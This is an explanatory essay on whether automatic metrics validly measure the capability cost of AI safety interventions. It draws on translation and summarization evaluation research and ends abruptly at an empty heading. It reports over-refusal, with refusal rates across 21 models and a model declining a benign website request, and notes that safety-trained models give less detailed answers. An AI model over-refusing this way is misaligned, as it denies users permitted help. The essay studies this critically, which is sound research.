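# Are automatic metrics valid for measuring the capability cost of safety interventions?

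## What a capability cost is and what it takes to detect one

A safety intervention is a change meant to reduce a language model's harmful output. Developers can change the model itself, its training data or its decoding (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's predictions). Detoxification aims to reduce rude, hateful or abusive text. Activation steering alters the model's internal activations while it runs, unlearning removes chosen knowledge, and refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. All of these can have side effects. A capability cost is any loss an intervention causes in the model's abilities or in the quality of its answers to harmless requests.

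Researchers also call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with first studying it, in 2021. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and do little harm to general capabilities. Overestimating the loss can therefore deter developers from using a safeguard that would have done almost no harm, while underestimating it leaves users with a worse model than its developers believe they have.

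The capability cost of a safety intervention is usually defined as a drop in score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a general evaluation suite before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is convenient, but it equates the cost with the change in the chosen score. To find out whether people would notice the damage, we have to distinguish the true cost from the measured cost.

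### Language, skill and helpfulness

An intervention can make a model's language ungrammatical, repetitive or incoherent. It can also destroy knowledge or skill. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The model's rate of harmful answers to harmful questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on longer safety examples that included reasoning reduced accuracy less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

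A model can keep its grammar and knowledge and still become less helpful. The clearest case is over-refusal, where a model refuses or hedges on a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt. Across 21 models, this rate ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look risky. One model declined to help a user set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech.

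Safety training can make a model less helpful even when it doesn't refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four safety-trained models with copies whose refusal mechanism they had disabled, and had another language model pick the more helpful answer to sensitive-looking but safe questions. On two of their three question sets, refusals explained little of the extra helpfulness lost by users writing in languages other than English. Even when both versions complied, the safety-trained one tended to be judged worse on practical detail and coverage. Yoon and colleagues chose sensitive-looking questions because ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a test made of ordinary tasks could miss this loss entirely.

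A capability cost is the loss of an ability that the safety intervention was not meant to remove, such as explaining the chemistry in a school textbook. Losing the ability to explain how to make a weapon doesn't count, because the intervention was meant to remove it.

### The automatic scores

The oldest of the common scores is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For a text of $N$ tokens,

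$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Lower is better, or so the usual reading goes.

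The formula has two different uses, and papers often call both "perplexity". In one, the modified model assigns probabilities to existing text, typically written by people. If the model never trained on that text, the average inside the exponential, with its minus sign, is the held-out loss. A rise after an intervention means that the model predicts ordinary writing less well. In the other use, the modified model generates the text and a second, unmodified model assigns the probabilities. This is the perplexity of generated text, and papers commonly use it as a proxy for fluency. The second model varies between papers, so their numbers are not on the same scale. For example, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) uses GPT-2 Large, and *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) uses OLMo2-13B.

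A fluency classifier is a small model trained to label text as acceptable or unacceptable, or as readable or gibberish. Papers usually report the share of a model's outputs that pass. Some also report a diversity score, such as the number of distinct words or word pairs relative to the length of the text, which drops when a model repeats itself.

Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with checkable answers. MMLU, the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to assess outputs. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the judge may compare two models' answers and choose the better one, which gives a win rate, or mark each answer as correct or incorrect, which gives an estimate of accuracy.

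### What one detoxification paper reports

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, are a fair example of ordinary practice. Their method starts by training a copy of GPT-2, an older language model, on hate speech. They then sample text that the original GPT-2 rates as much more probable than the hateful copy does, and train other models on that text. To test the result they let each model continue prompts about social groups, 25 times per prompt and for at most 20 tokens, and a classifier scores the continuations for toxicity. The other scores are the perplexity of the continuations under LLaMA2-7B, their diversity, and accuracy on MMLU. Here are the results for one of the models, OPT-6.7B, at two strengths of training:

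| Score | Original | Weaker training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Perplexity of generated text (lower counts as better) | 17.30 | 16.57 | 10.62 |
| Distinct word pairs, relative to length | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 34.36 | 34.10 | 30.18 |

Stronger training removes most of the toxicity, and judged by perplexity, the model also appears to write much better than before. Yet diversity falls by a third, and accuracy falls by about four points. Guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model loses nearly half of its margin over guessing. Lu and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the text fluent with a minor loss of diversity. They report no human ratings of the text, so the paper doesn't show which of these numbers match readers' judgments. None of the numbers measures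 helpfulness either, since continuing a sentence for 20 tokens is different from answering a request.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers can test whether a metric's scores deserve trust by collecting human ratings of a set of outputs, running the metric on the same outputs and comparing the results. This is called metric validation, or meta-evaluation. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines criterion validity as correlation with a reference standard and notes that human labels are the most widely used standard in language research. Researchers can express the agreement between metric and standard in several ways, and each measures something different.

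Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the metric's scores and the human scores follow a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how closely they agree on the order of the outputs. According to *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), a few extreme scores can dominate Pearson's correlation, and rank correlation treats a trivial difference between two outputs like a large one.

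Pairwise accuracy is closer to how people use metrics in practice. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, take every pair of systems, subtract one system's score from the other's, do the same with the average human ratings, and count how often the two differences have the same sign:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in which metric and people favour the same system}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

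A metric with high pairwise accuracy usually picks the better of two systems. But a capability cost is the size of the gap between them, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far the metric misjudges that size.

Cohen's kappa applies to labels, such as "fluent" and "broken", and corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose people call 90 of 100 outputs fluent. A classifier that calls everything fluent agrees with them 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The correction can be large in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges against expert preferences between chatbot answers, and the judge with the highest kappa agreed with the experts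 84.9% of the time yet had a kappa of only 0.511. (The raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, so the handling of ties may explain part of the gap.)

All these measures also depend on what researchers compare. At the segment level, they compare scores for single outputs, such as one translated sentence. At the system level, they first average each system's scores over a whole test set, as *MetaMetrics* (2024) does before computing its system-level correlation. Averaging cancels much of the random error, so the same metric can do well at one level and poorly at the other. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results in which BLEU, an old translation metric, had correlations above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for sentences. A capability cost is a system-level quantity because it is the difference between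 the original model's average score and the modified model's.

### How an accurate metric can miss a cost

Let $Q$ be the true average quality of a model's outputs, $M$ the average score that a metric gives them, and $e$ the metric's average error, so that $M = Q + e$. Write "before" for the original model and "after" for the modified one. Subtracting gives

$$\underbrace{M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}}}_{\text{measured cost}} = \underbrace{Q_{\text{before}} - Q_{\text{after}}}_{\text{true cost}} + \underbrace{(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}})}_{\text{change in the error}}.$$

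Suppose true quality is 70 points out of 100 before an intervention and 65 after it, and the metric overrates the original model by 2 points and the modified model by 7. Both models then score 72. The measured cost is 5 + (2 − 7) = 0, so a paper that relies on this metric will report that the intervention had no capability cost.

The error that matters, then, is differential error, meaning error that differs between the original and the modified model. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes an LLM judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low, so that its correlation with people is 0.95 but its kappa is only 0.45. This judge would still be suitable for measuring a capability cost, because the 0.3 points cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. A metric with small errors in opposite directions for the two models would be worse. Scoring more outputs reduces random noise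 but not differential error.

When a judge gives yes-or-no labels, its errors can shrink a measured capability cost or turn it into an apparent gain. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones from either model, and the true share of good answers drops from 80% to 70%, the judge's pass rate drops from 74% to 66%. The measured cost is then 8 points instead of 10. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that equal error rates shrink the difference but keep its direction for any judge that does better than chance. But if the judge passes 40% of the modified model's bad answers, it passes 75% of that model's answers overall, and the cost appears as a one-point gain. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a judge that is equally accurate on both versions and one whose accuracy depends on the version.

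This happens with real scorers. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic pipeline that checked whether models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists under six different prompts. Pooled over all prompts, the pipeline had a good F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. In a matched comparison of two prompts, the pipeline found a difference of 9.3 percentage points, while the reference rater found 2.3. That rater was also a language model, so the 7-point discrepancy is between two automatic scorers. Crayton compared prompts, whereas a safety study compares models, but the algebra is the same. Li compared systems and found that one LLM judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents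 because it penalized a procedural habit that did not affect whether the task succeeded.

### The argument behind a finding of no cost

Unchanged scores after a safety intervention show that the model is as good as before only if five premises hold.

1. Human ratings are the right standard. Validation puts them in the place of true quality, $Q$, so a metric that agrees with people can be no better a guide to the damage than the people who did the rating.

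2. The metric agreed with human ratings where researchers checked it. This is what a validation study tests directly, on particular outputs, at the system or the segment level, and with a particular measure of agreement.

3. That agreement carries over to the kind of damage that interventions cause. Researchers may have checked a metric on the output of ordinary translation systems, for instance, and then apply it to text from a model whose activations someone has altered. The premise is that the metric's error stays about the same on such text.

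4. The agreement holds for differences as small as those that researchers are trying to measure. Telling a good system from a bad one is an easier task than registering a loss of one or two points between two versions of the same model.

5. Nobody tuned the intervention on the metric. Tuning includes training a model to raise the score, and Ryan and colleagues show that their learned metrics can serve as a training reward. It also includes merely picking settings by the score. Lu and colleagues chose UniDetox's own settings by toxicity alone, but for three rival methods they searched for the least toxic settings whose perplexity stayed within 10% of the highest that UniDetox had produced. Perplexity thus helped to select the versions of those methods whose perplexity the paper then reports.

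## What translation research learned by checking metrics against people

Machine translation has a long record of metric validation, and much of it comes from WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the annual Conference on Machine Translation. WMT organises competitions called shared tasks. In the main one, teams translate the same texts with their systems and people rate the results. In another, teams submit automatic metrics, and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with the human ratings. Choosing between two translation systems is much like comparing a model before and after a safety intervention, because in both cases the developer needs to know which version writes better text and by how much.

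### How BLEU works

BLEU dates from 2002 and researchers still report it. It compares a system's output with a reference, which is a translation of the same source text by a person. The comparison uses n-grams, meaning sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. (An n-gram that the output repeats counts only as often as the reference contains it.) BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a penalty for short output:

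$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is *the committee will publish its report on Friday* and a system writes *the committee will publish its report on Monday*, seven of its eight words match, as do six of seven word pairs, five of six triples and four of five four-word sequences. These fractions multiply to one half, whose fourth root is 0.84, so the system scores 84 even though the day is wrong. A second system correctly writes *on Friday the panel will release its findings*, but it scores zero because it matches five of eight words and one word pair but no triples. A third system that stops after *the committee will publish* has perfect precision, and only the length penalty lowers its score to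 37.

In practice BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so one unlucky paraphrase doesn't produce a zero, and some of these errors average out. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that serious problems remain. One is that an output can often be reordered in many ways without lowering its score. If the output is cut wherever two neighbouring words don't form a pair found in the reference, every matching n-gram lies inside a single piece, so the pieces can go in any order without losing a match. The correct sentence about the panel breaks into seven pieces, which allows 5,040 orders. Most are nonsense, such as *findings the on Friday release panel its will*, yet they match the reference just as well as the correct sentence does.

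Callison-Burch and colleagues also pointed to a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English systems in which the system people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. A higher BLEU score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Later metrics do not require words to match exactly. chrF compares sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare embeddings, which are a neural network's numerical representations of words in context, so a synonym can count as a match.

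COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the versions in current use. COMET-22 takes the source text, the output and the reference as input, and was trained mainly on WMT ratings. The related metric CometKiwi works without a reference. MetricX-25 is based on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023.

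The learned metrics did well in a large early comparison. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, who proposed pairwise accuracy in 2021, collected 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems. COMET favoured the same system as the raters in about 83% of pairs, and BLEU did in about 75%. The researchers concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back the development of better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

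### Crowd workers and professional translators

A validation result also depends on who supplies the ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark errors in the output of the top WMT 2020 systems for two language pairs. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine output, and some learned metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. A metric that reproduced the crowd workers' ranking would have passed validation in 2020 despite misranking the systems by professional standards.

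The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which typically subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. WMT now also uses a quicker scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark the errors and then score the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In 2025 the organisers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

### Outliers and close competitors

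A few very bad systems can give a metric a high correlation with human ratings even if it can't rank the good systems. Suppose people give four systems average ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 31, 30, 30 and 31. The correlation is zero. If we add a much worse fifth system, with a human rating of 40 and a metric score of 10, Pearson's correlation rises to 0.995, but the metric is still useless for choosing among the first four. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that such outliers had inflated correlations in real validation results, and that agreement between metrics and people was lower among systems of similar quality.

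Newer metrics have the same weakness. *In the Blind* (2026) compares MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, with human ratings from WMT25. All three correlated less well with the ratings among high-quality translations than across the full set from 37 systems. On pairs of individual translations, they agreed with human preference only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

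Safety studies usually compare a model with a slightly changed copy of itself, so they need evidence that a metric agrees with human ratings when systems are of similar quality. They can also recreate the outlier effect by accident. If a study tries several strengths of an intervention and the strongest one makes the model produce gibberish, almost any metric will correlate well with human ratings across the settings. That correlation is weak evidence that the metric works at the mild settings a developer might use.

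### Scoring the metrics more finely

Pairwise accuracy is less sensitive to one extreme value than Pearson's correlation, though every easy comparison with a terrible system still raises it. It also gives the same credit for a clear difference as for one that could be chance. WMT therefore now uses soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, write it as

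$$\mathrm{SPA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\left(1-\left|p^{\text{human}}_{ij}-p^{\text{metric}}_{ij}\right|\right),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of system pairs and each $p_{ij}$ is a p-value for the claim that system $j$ is better than system $i$. To get it, researchers randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual segments, many times over, and count how often the shuffled scores give $j$ at least as large a lead as the real ones. A value near 0 means that $j$ is clearly better, a value near 1 that $i$ is, and a value near 0.5 that the scores barely separate them. Suppose the p-value is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.45 for the metric. Both lean towards $j$, so pairwise accuracy awards a full point. Soft pairwise accuracy awards only 0.57, because the people found a clear difference and the metric found almost none.

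Ties are a different problem, which arises when metrics are checked on single segments. People often give two translations the same rating, especially when neither contains an error, while a metric that produces long decimals almost never does. Tie-calibrated accuracy therefore treats two metric scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, which evaluators choose separately for each metric to maximise its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the metric matches the human verdict of better, worse or equal. WMT compares only translations of the same source segment, so a metric's accuracy doesn't improve if its scores track how hard the source texts are.

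### The 2025 results

The WMT25 evaluation task covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. The organisers deliberately picked difficult source texts. They compared 48 automatic raters, including 12 general-purpose language models that they simply prompted to score translations. These are some of the averages that Lavie and colleagues report for the 14 language pairs with references:

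| Metric | System level (soft pairwise accuracy) | Segment level (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Baseline that reads only the output | 0.572 | 0.494 |
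| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges performed best at the system level but did poorly on single segments. Claude 4, for example, was among the best at ranking systems but among the worst at ranking individual translations. The system-level results matter more for measuring a capability cost, while the segment-level results matter more for finding the particular answers that an intervention has made worse.

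The organisers were surprised that YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked so high, since learned metrics had beaten them in recent years. Lavie and colleagues suspect that harder and longer texts, fewer segments and a wider range of languages contributed, but they don't claim to have explained the result. Switching from soft to ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the scores. Anyone who relies on CometKiwi should be worried that a baseline that reads only the output ranked systems better than CometKiwi did, even though it couldn't check translations against the source text.

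Metrics that use references also depend on the quality of those references. Human translations can no longer be assumed to be a gold standard. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), they reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Lavie and colleagues found that the system-level agreement of BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 was about 0.15 lower with poor references than with good ones. *REBEAL* (2026) reports a more controlled test with nine translation systems. Swapping named entities in the references reversed the order of eight of the 36 system pairs under chrF and BERTScore, and of two or three under xCOMET and MetricX.

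The programme for WMT26, held in October 2026, lists the evaluation task's findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators" (Machine Translate, *WMT26*). *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, similarly found that open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters correlated better with human ratings at the system level than traditional neural metrics did. The organisers also changed how reference translations are produced. They now come from edited machine translations or from automatic generation and selection, and in a new subtask, metrics must identify translations with no errors (WMT, 2026). Judging a translation against its source is a narrower task than judging whether an answer is helpful, so the success of LLM judges here doesn't establish how well they do elsewhere.

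### How large a difference has to be

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how large a difference in metric score must be before people notice it. Lavie and colleagues updated the answer for WMT25. For every pair of systems, they tested whether the human ratings differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human ratings for each difference in metric score, and found the score difference at which that probability reaches 80%.

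They also did a second calculation, for the point at which the metric's own scores are 80% likely to differ significantly. The two thresholds are far apart:

| Metric | Difference that is probably significant in the metric's own scores | Difference that probably goes with a significant human difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
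| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For these metrics, the human threshold is three to five times the metric's own. A researcher can therefore find a statistically significant gap of one BLEU point and have little reason to expect that raters would find a difference too. The significance test shows only that the gap would probably appear in a different sample of sentences, not that the translations differ in quality.

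The thresholds don't prove that smaller differences are harmless, though, because a smaller difference would become significant if people rated more segments. The thresholds also pool 14 language pairs, and Lavie and colleagues warn against using them in place of human evaluation. Detecting smaller losses requires more human ratings, or a method such as prediction-powered evaluation, which combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies this method to translation metrics.

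### Systems that choose their output with a metric

Many translation systems generate several candidate translations and keep the one with the highest metric score. Others use a metric as the reward during training. Both practices can improve translations, but they also favor translations that the metric overrates. In the extreme case where 100 candidates are equally good and the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning score overstates quality by about 5 points on average. A system that doesn't select its output this way doesn't have its scores inflated in this way, so the comparison between the two has differential error.

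Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* before the human ratings were ready. For most languages, they averaged three learned metrics and two LLM judges, and they warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in that average. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. In the later human ratings, it placed considerably lower, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

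The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show how the average came about:

| Score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT well above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. Averaging the five scores did little to correct the error, because the three learned metrics were wrong in the same direction. For Bhojpuri, where the organisers trusted only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, Shy-hunyuan-MT's combined rank was 11.5 and Gemini's was 1.0. That drop could partly reflect a real weakness in Bhojpuri. Human evaluators also rated Shy-hunyuan-MT as a good system, the best of the smaller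 open ones, so its lead on the learned metrics partly reflected real quality.

A follow-up by Lavie and colleagues provides stronger evidence that optimisation distorts the metrics. They repeated the validation using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have tuned on a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.77. Much of COMET's disadvantage in the main results therefore came from the systems tested, some of which had probably trained on COMET or used it to choose their output. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that was used in its training.

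The same advice applies to safety interventions, including those whose settings a researcher merely picked by perplexity.

### Adequacy and fluency

Translation researchers distinguish adequacy, which is faithfulness to the source's meaning, from fluency, which is grammatical, natural wording. Shayegh and colleagues sorted the errors that professional annotators had marked at WMT in 2023 and 2024 into these two classes and ranked the systems by each. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the dataset, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. No single score can match both rankings on such a pair, and current metrics generally agree more with the adequacy ranking.

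The way WMT validates metrics encourages this. The combined human score adds up both classes of error, but the systems at WMT differ more in adequacy than in fluency (the variance of their average scores was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency). As a result, the combined score ordered 96% of system pairs the same way as adequacy alone, but only 76% the same way as fluency alone. A metric could therefore do well in this validation while measuring fluency badly.

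Shayegh and colleagues then constructed artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency. Among these, the combined human score agreed with fluency on 82% of pairs and with adequacy on 62%. The human scoring rules were the same, so the change came from the choice of systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) builds on this work and lets researchers adjust the balance between adequacy and fluency when they validate a metric.

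An intervention that makes a model repetitive or ungrammatical mostly damages its fluency. If WMT validated a metric on systems that were all fluent but mistranslated at different rates, the metric might detect little of that damage, even if it agreed well with people overall. A safety researcher needs to know how the systems in the validation study differed from one another before using the metric.

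### Damage that the metrics missed

WMT also invites researchers to build challenge sets, collections of examples designed to expose a metric's weaknesses. CoDrift, one of the four sets from 2025, contains 3,326 translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The irrelevant text varies in length and in how close it stays to the topic. Metrics that work without a reference, including CometKiwi and versions of MetricX, often gave these translations high scores. Another set, GAMBIT+, pairs translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation when the source doesn't specify it. The two scores should be nearly identical, but the average gap ranged from under 4% for some metrics to over 100% for one.

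Automatic metrics also missed errors that appeared without specially constructed examples. Several systems at WMT25 wrote in the wrong dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had used automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate, and those scores hadn't revealed the problem. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all systems instead of dropping those with low automatic scores (WMT, 2026).

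Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric could find catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10 out of 100. They gave every metric the cut-off that produced its best F1 score. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and BLEU 18%. For Egyptian Arabic, the second annotator reached 98% and the best metrics 84%, but a baseline that read only the source text reached 76% because catastrophic translations were so common. For Icelandic, GPT-4.1 did better than the second annotator, with 54% against 46%. The large human advantage appeared where the failure was a kind that ordinary translation systems rarely produce.

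### Which premises the translation record tests

When professionals re-rated the WMT 2020 translation systems, they ranked them differently from the original raters, who had different training. Researchers who treat human ratings as the right standard, or claim that "people would notice" a difference, therefore need to specify which people they mean.

The BLEU examples and the WMT25 results show how well metrics agree with human ratings where researchers have checked. The best metrics agree well on whole systems, but none comes close to that on single translations. It is more doubtful that the agreement extends to the damage interventions cause, given the drifting translations, the wrong scripts and the way validation favours adequacy. None of these studies tested a model after steering or unlearning, so they show only that a metric's error can change with the kind of damage.

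The outlier effect and the score thresholds both weaken the premise that metrics agree with human raters on small differences. A two-point BLEU gap is well within the range where raters may find no difference, and they could find a loss even when the score is unchanged. Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall in the human ranking is a reason to check how the settings were chosen in every safety study, rather than assume that nobody tuned the intervention on the metric.

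## What summarization adds: several kinds of quality and small differences between systems

Unlike a translation, which has to keep everything in its source, a summary has to leave most of it out, so two good summaries of the same article can differ in content as well as wording. Good chatbot answers to the same question can differ in this way too, so in this respect summarization is a better guide than translation to measuring how much a safety intervention reduces capability.

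### ROUGE and four kinds of quality

The usual summarization metric is ROUGE, which dates from 2004. Like BLEU, it counts the n-grams that an output shares with a reference written by a person. If the summary contains $s$ n-grams, the reference contains $r$, and $m$ of them match, the score is

$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}N} = \frac{2m}{s+r},$$

which papers usually multiply by 100. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the summarization papers it surveyed from recent conferences.

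ROUGE can score a false summary above an accurate one. If the reference is *the council rejected the bridge because it cost too much*, a summary that changes *rejected* to *approved* gets a ROUGE-1 score of 90, while the accurate *councillors voted down the crossing as too expensive* gets 22. *References Matter* scored human-written summaries of the same news articles against each other, and their ROUGE-L averaged only 28.5.

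A summary can be good in one way and bad in another, so better references would solve only part of the problem. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate four qualities separately. Coherence is how well the sentences build on each other, and consistency is whether the source supports every statement. Fluency is how well the individual sentences are written, and relevance is whether the summary includes the important content without padding or redundancy.

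On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated GPT-2 higher than NEUSUM for coherence (3.6 to 3.2), but they rated NEUSUM, which copies whole sentences from the article, higher for consistency (almost 5 to 3.4). A single score that ranks one system above the other must therefore differ from the experts' ranking on one of these qualities.

### How well metrics match each quality

SummEval contains ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary, and the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. One summary was accurate but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, apparently because they treated the repetition as a factual problem.

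Fabbri and colleagues therefore compared the metrics with the experts only, using Kendall's tau. This is the share of system pairs that metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0 means 50% pairwise accuracy and a tau of 0.5 means 75%. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
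| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Share of repeated word pairs | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |

Most metrics did worst on coherence, as expected, since matching short sequences of words reveals little about how one sentence leads to the next. The high figures for consistency are weaker evidence for the metrics than they seem, because the average length of copied passages predicted consistency almost as well as ROUGE-3 did. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that n-gram metrics did well here because most of the systems copied heavily from the article. A model that paraphrased accurately could lose ROUGE points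 without becoming less consistent.

The last row matters for interventions that make a model repeat itself. Repetition correlated more strongly with low relevance than with low fluency, probably because raters were instructed to penalise redundancy under relevance. A researcher who validated a diversity score against fluency ratings alone could therefore conclude that repetition hardly bothers people.

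The exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only 16 systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and relevance. The dataset's original references were also poor. The experts rated the first three sentences of the article above the reference summary on all four qualities. Fabbri and colleagues used ten additional references per article, but most summarization datasets have only one. *References Matter* found that when ROUGE used a single reference, replacing it with another human-written one often changed how the systems ranked.

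### Systems half a point apart

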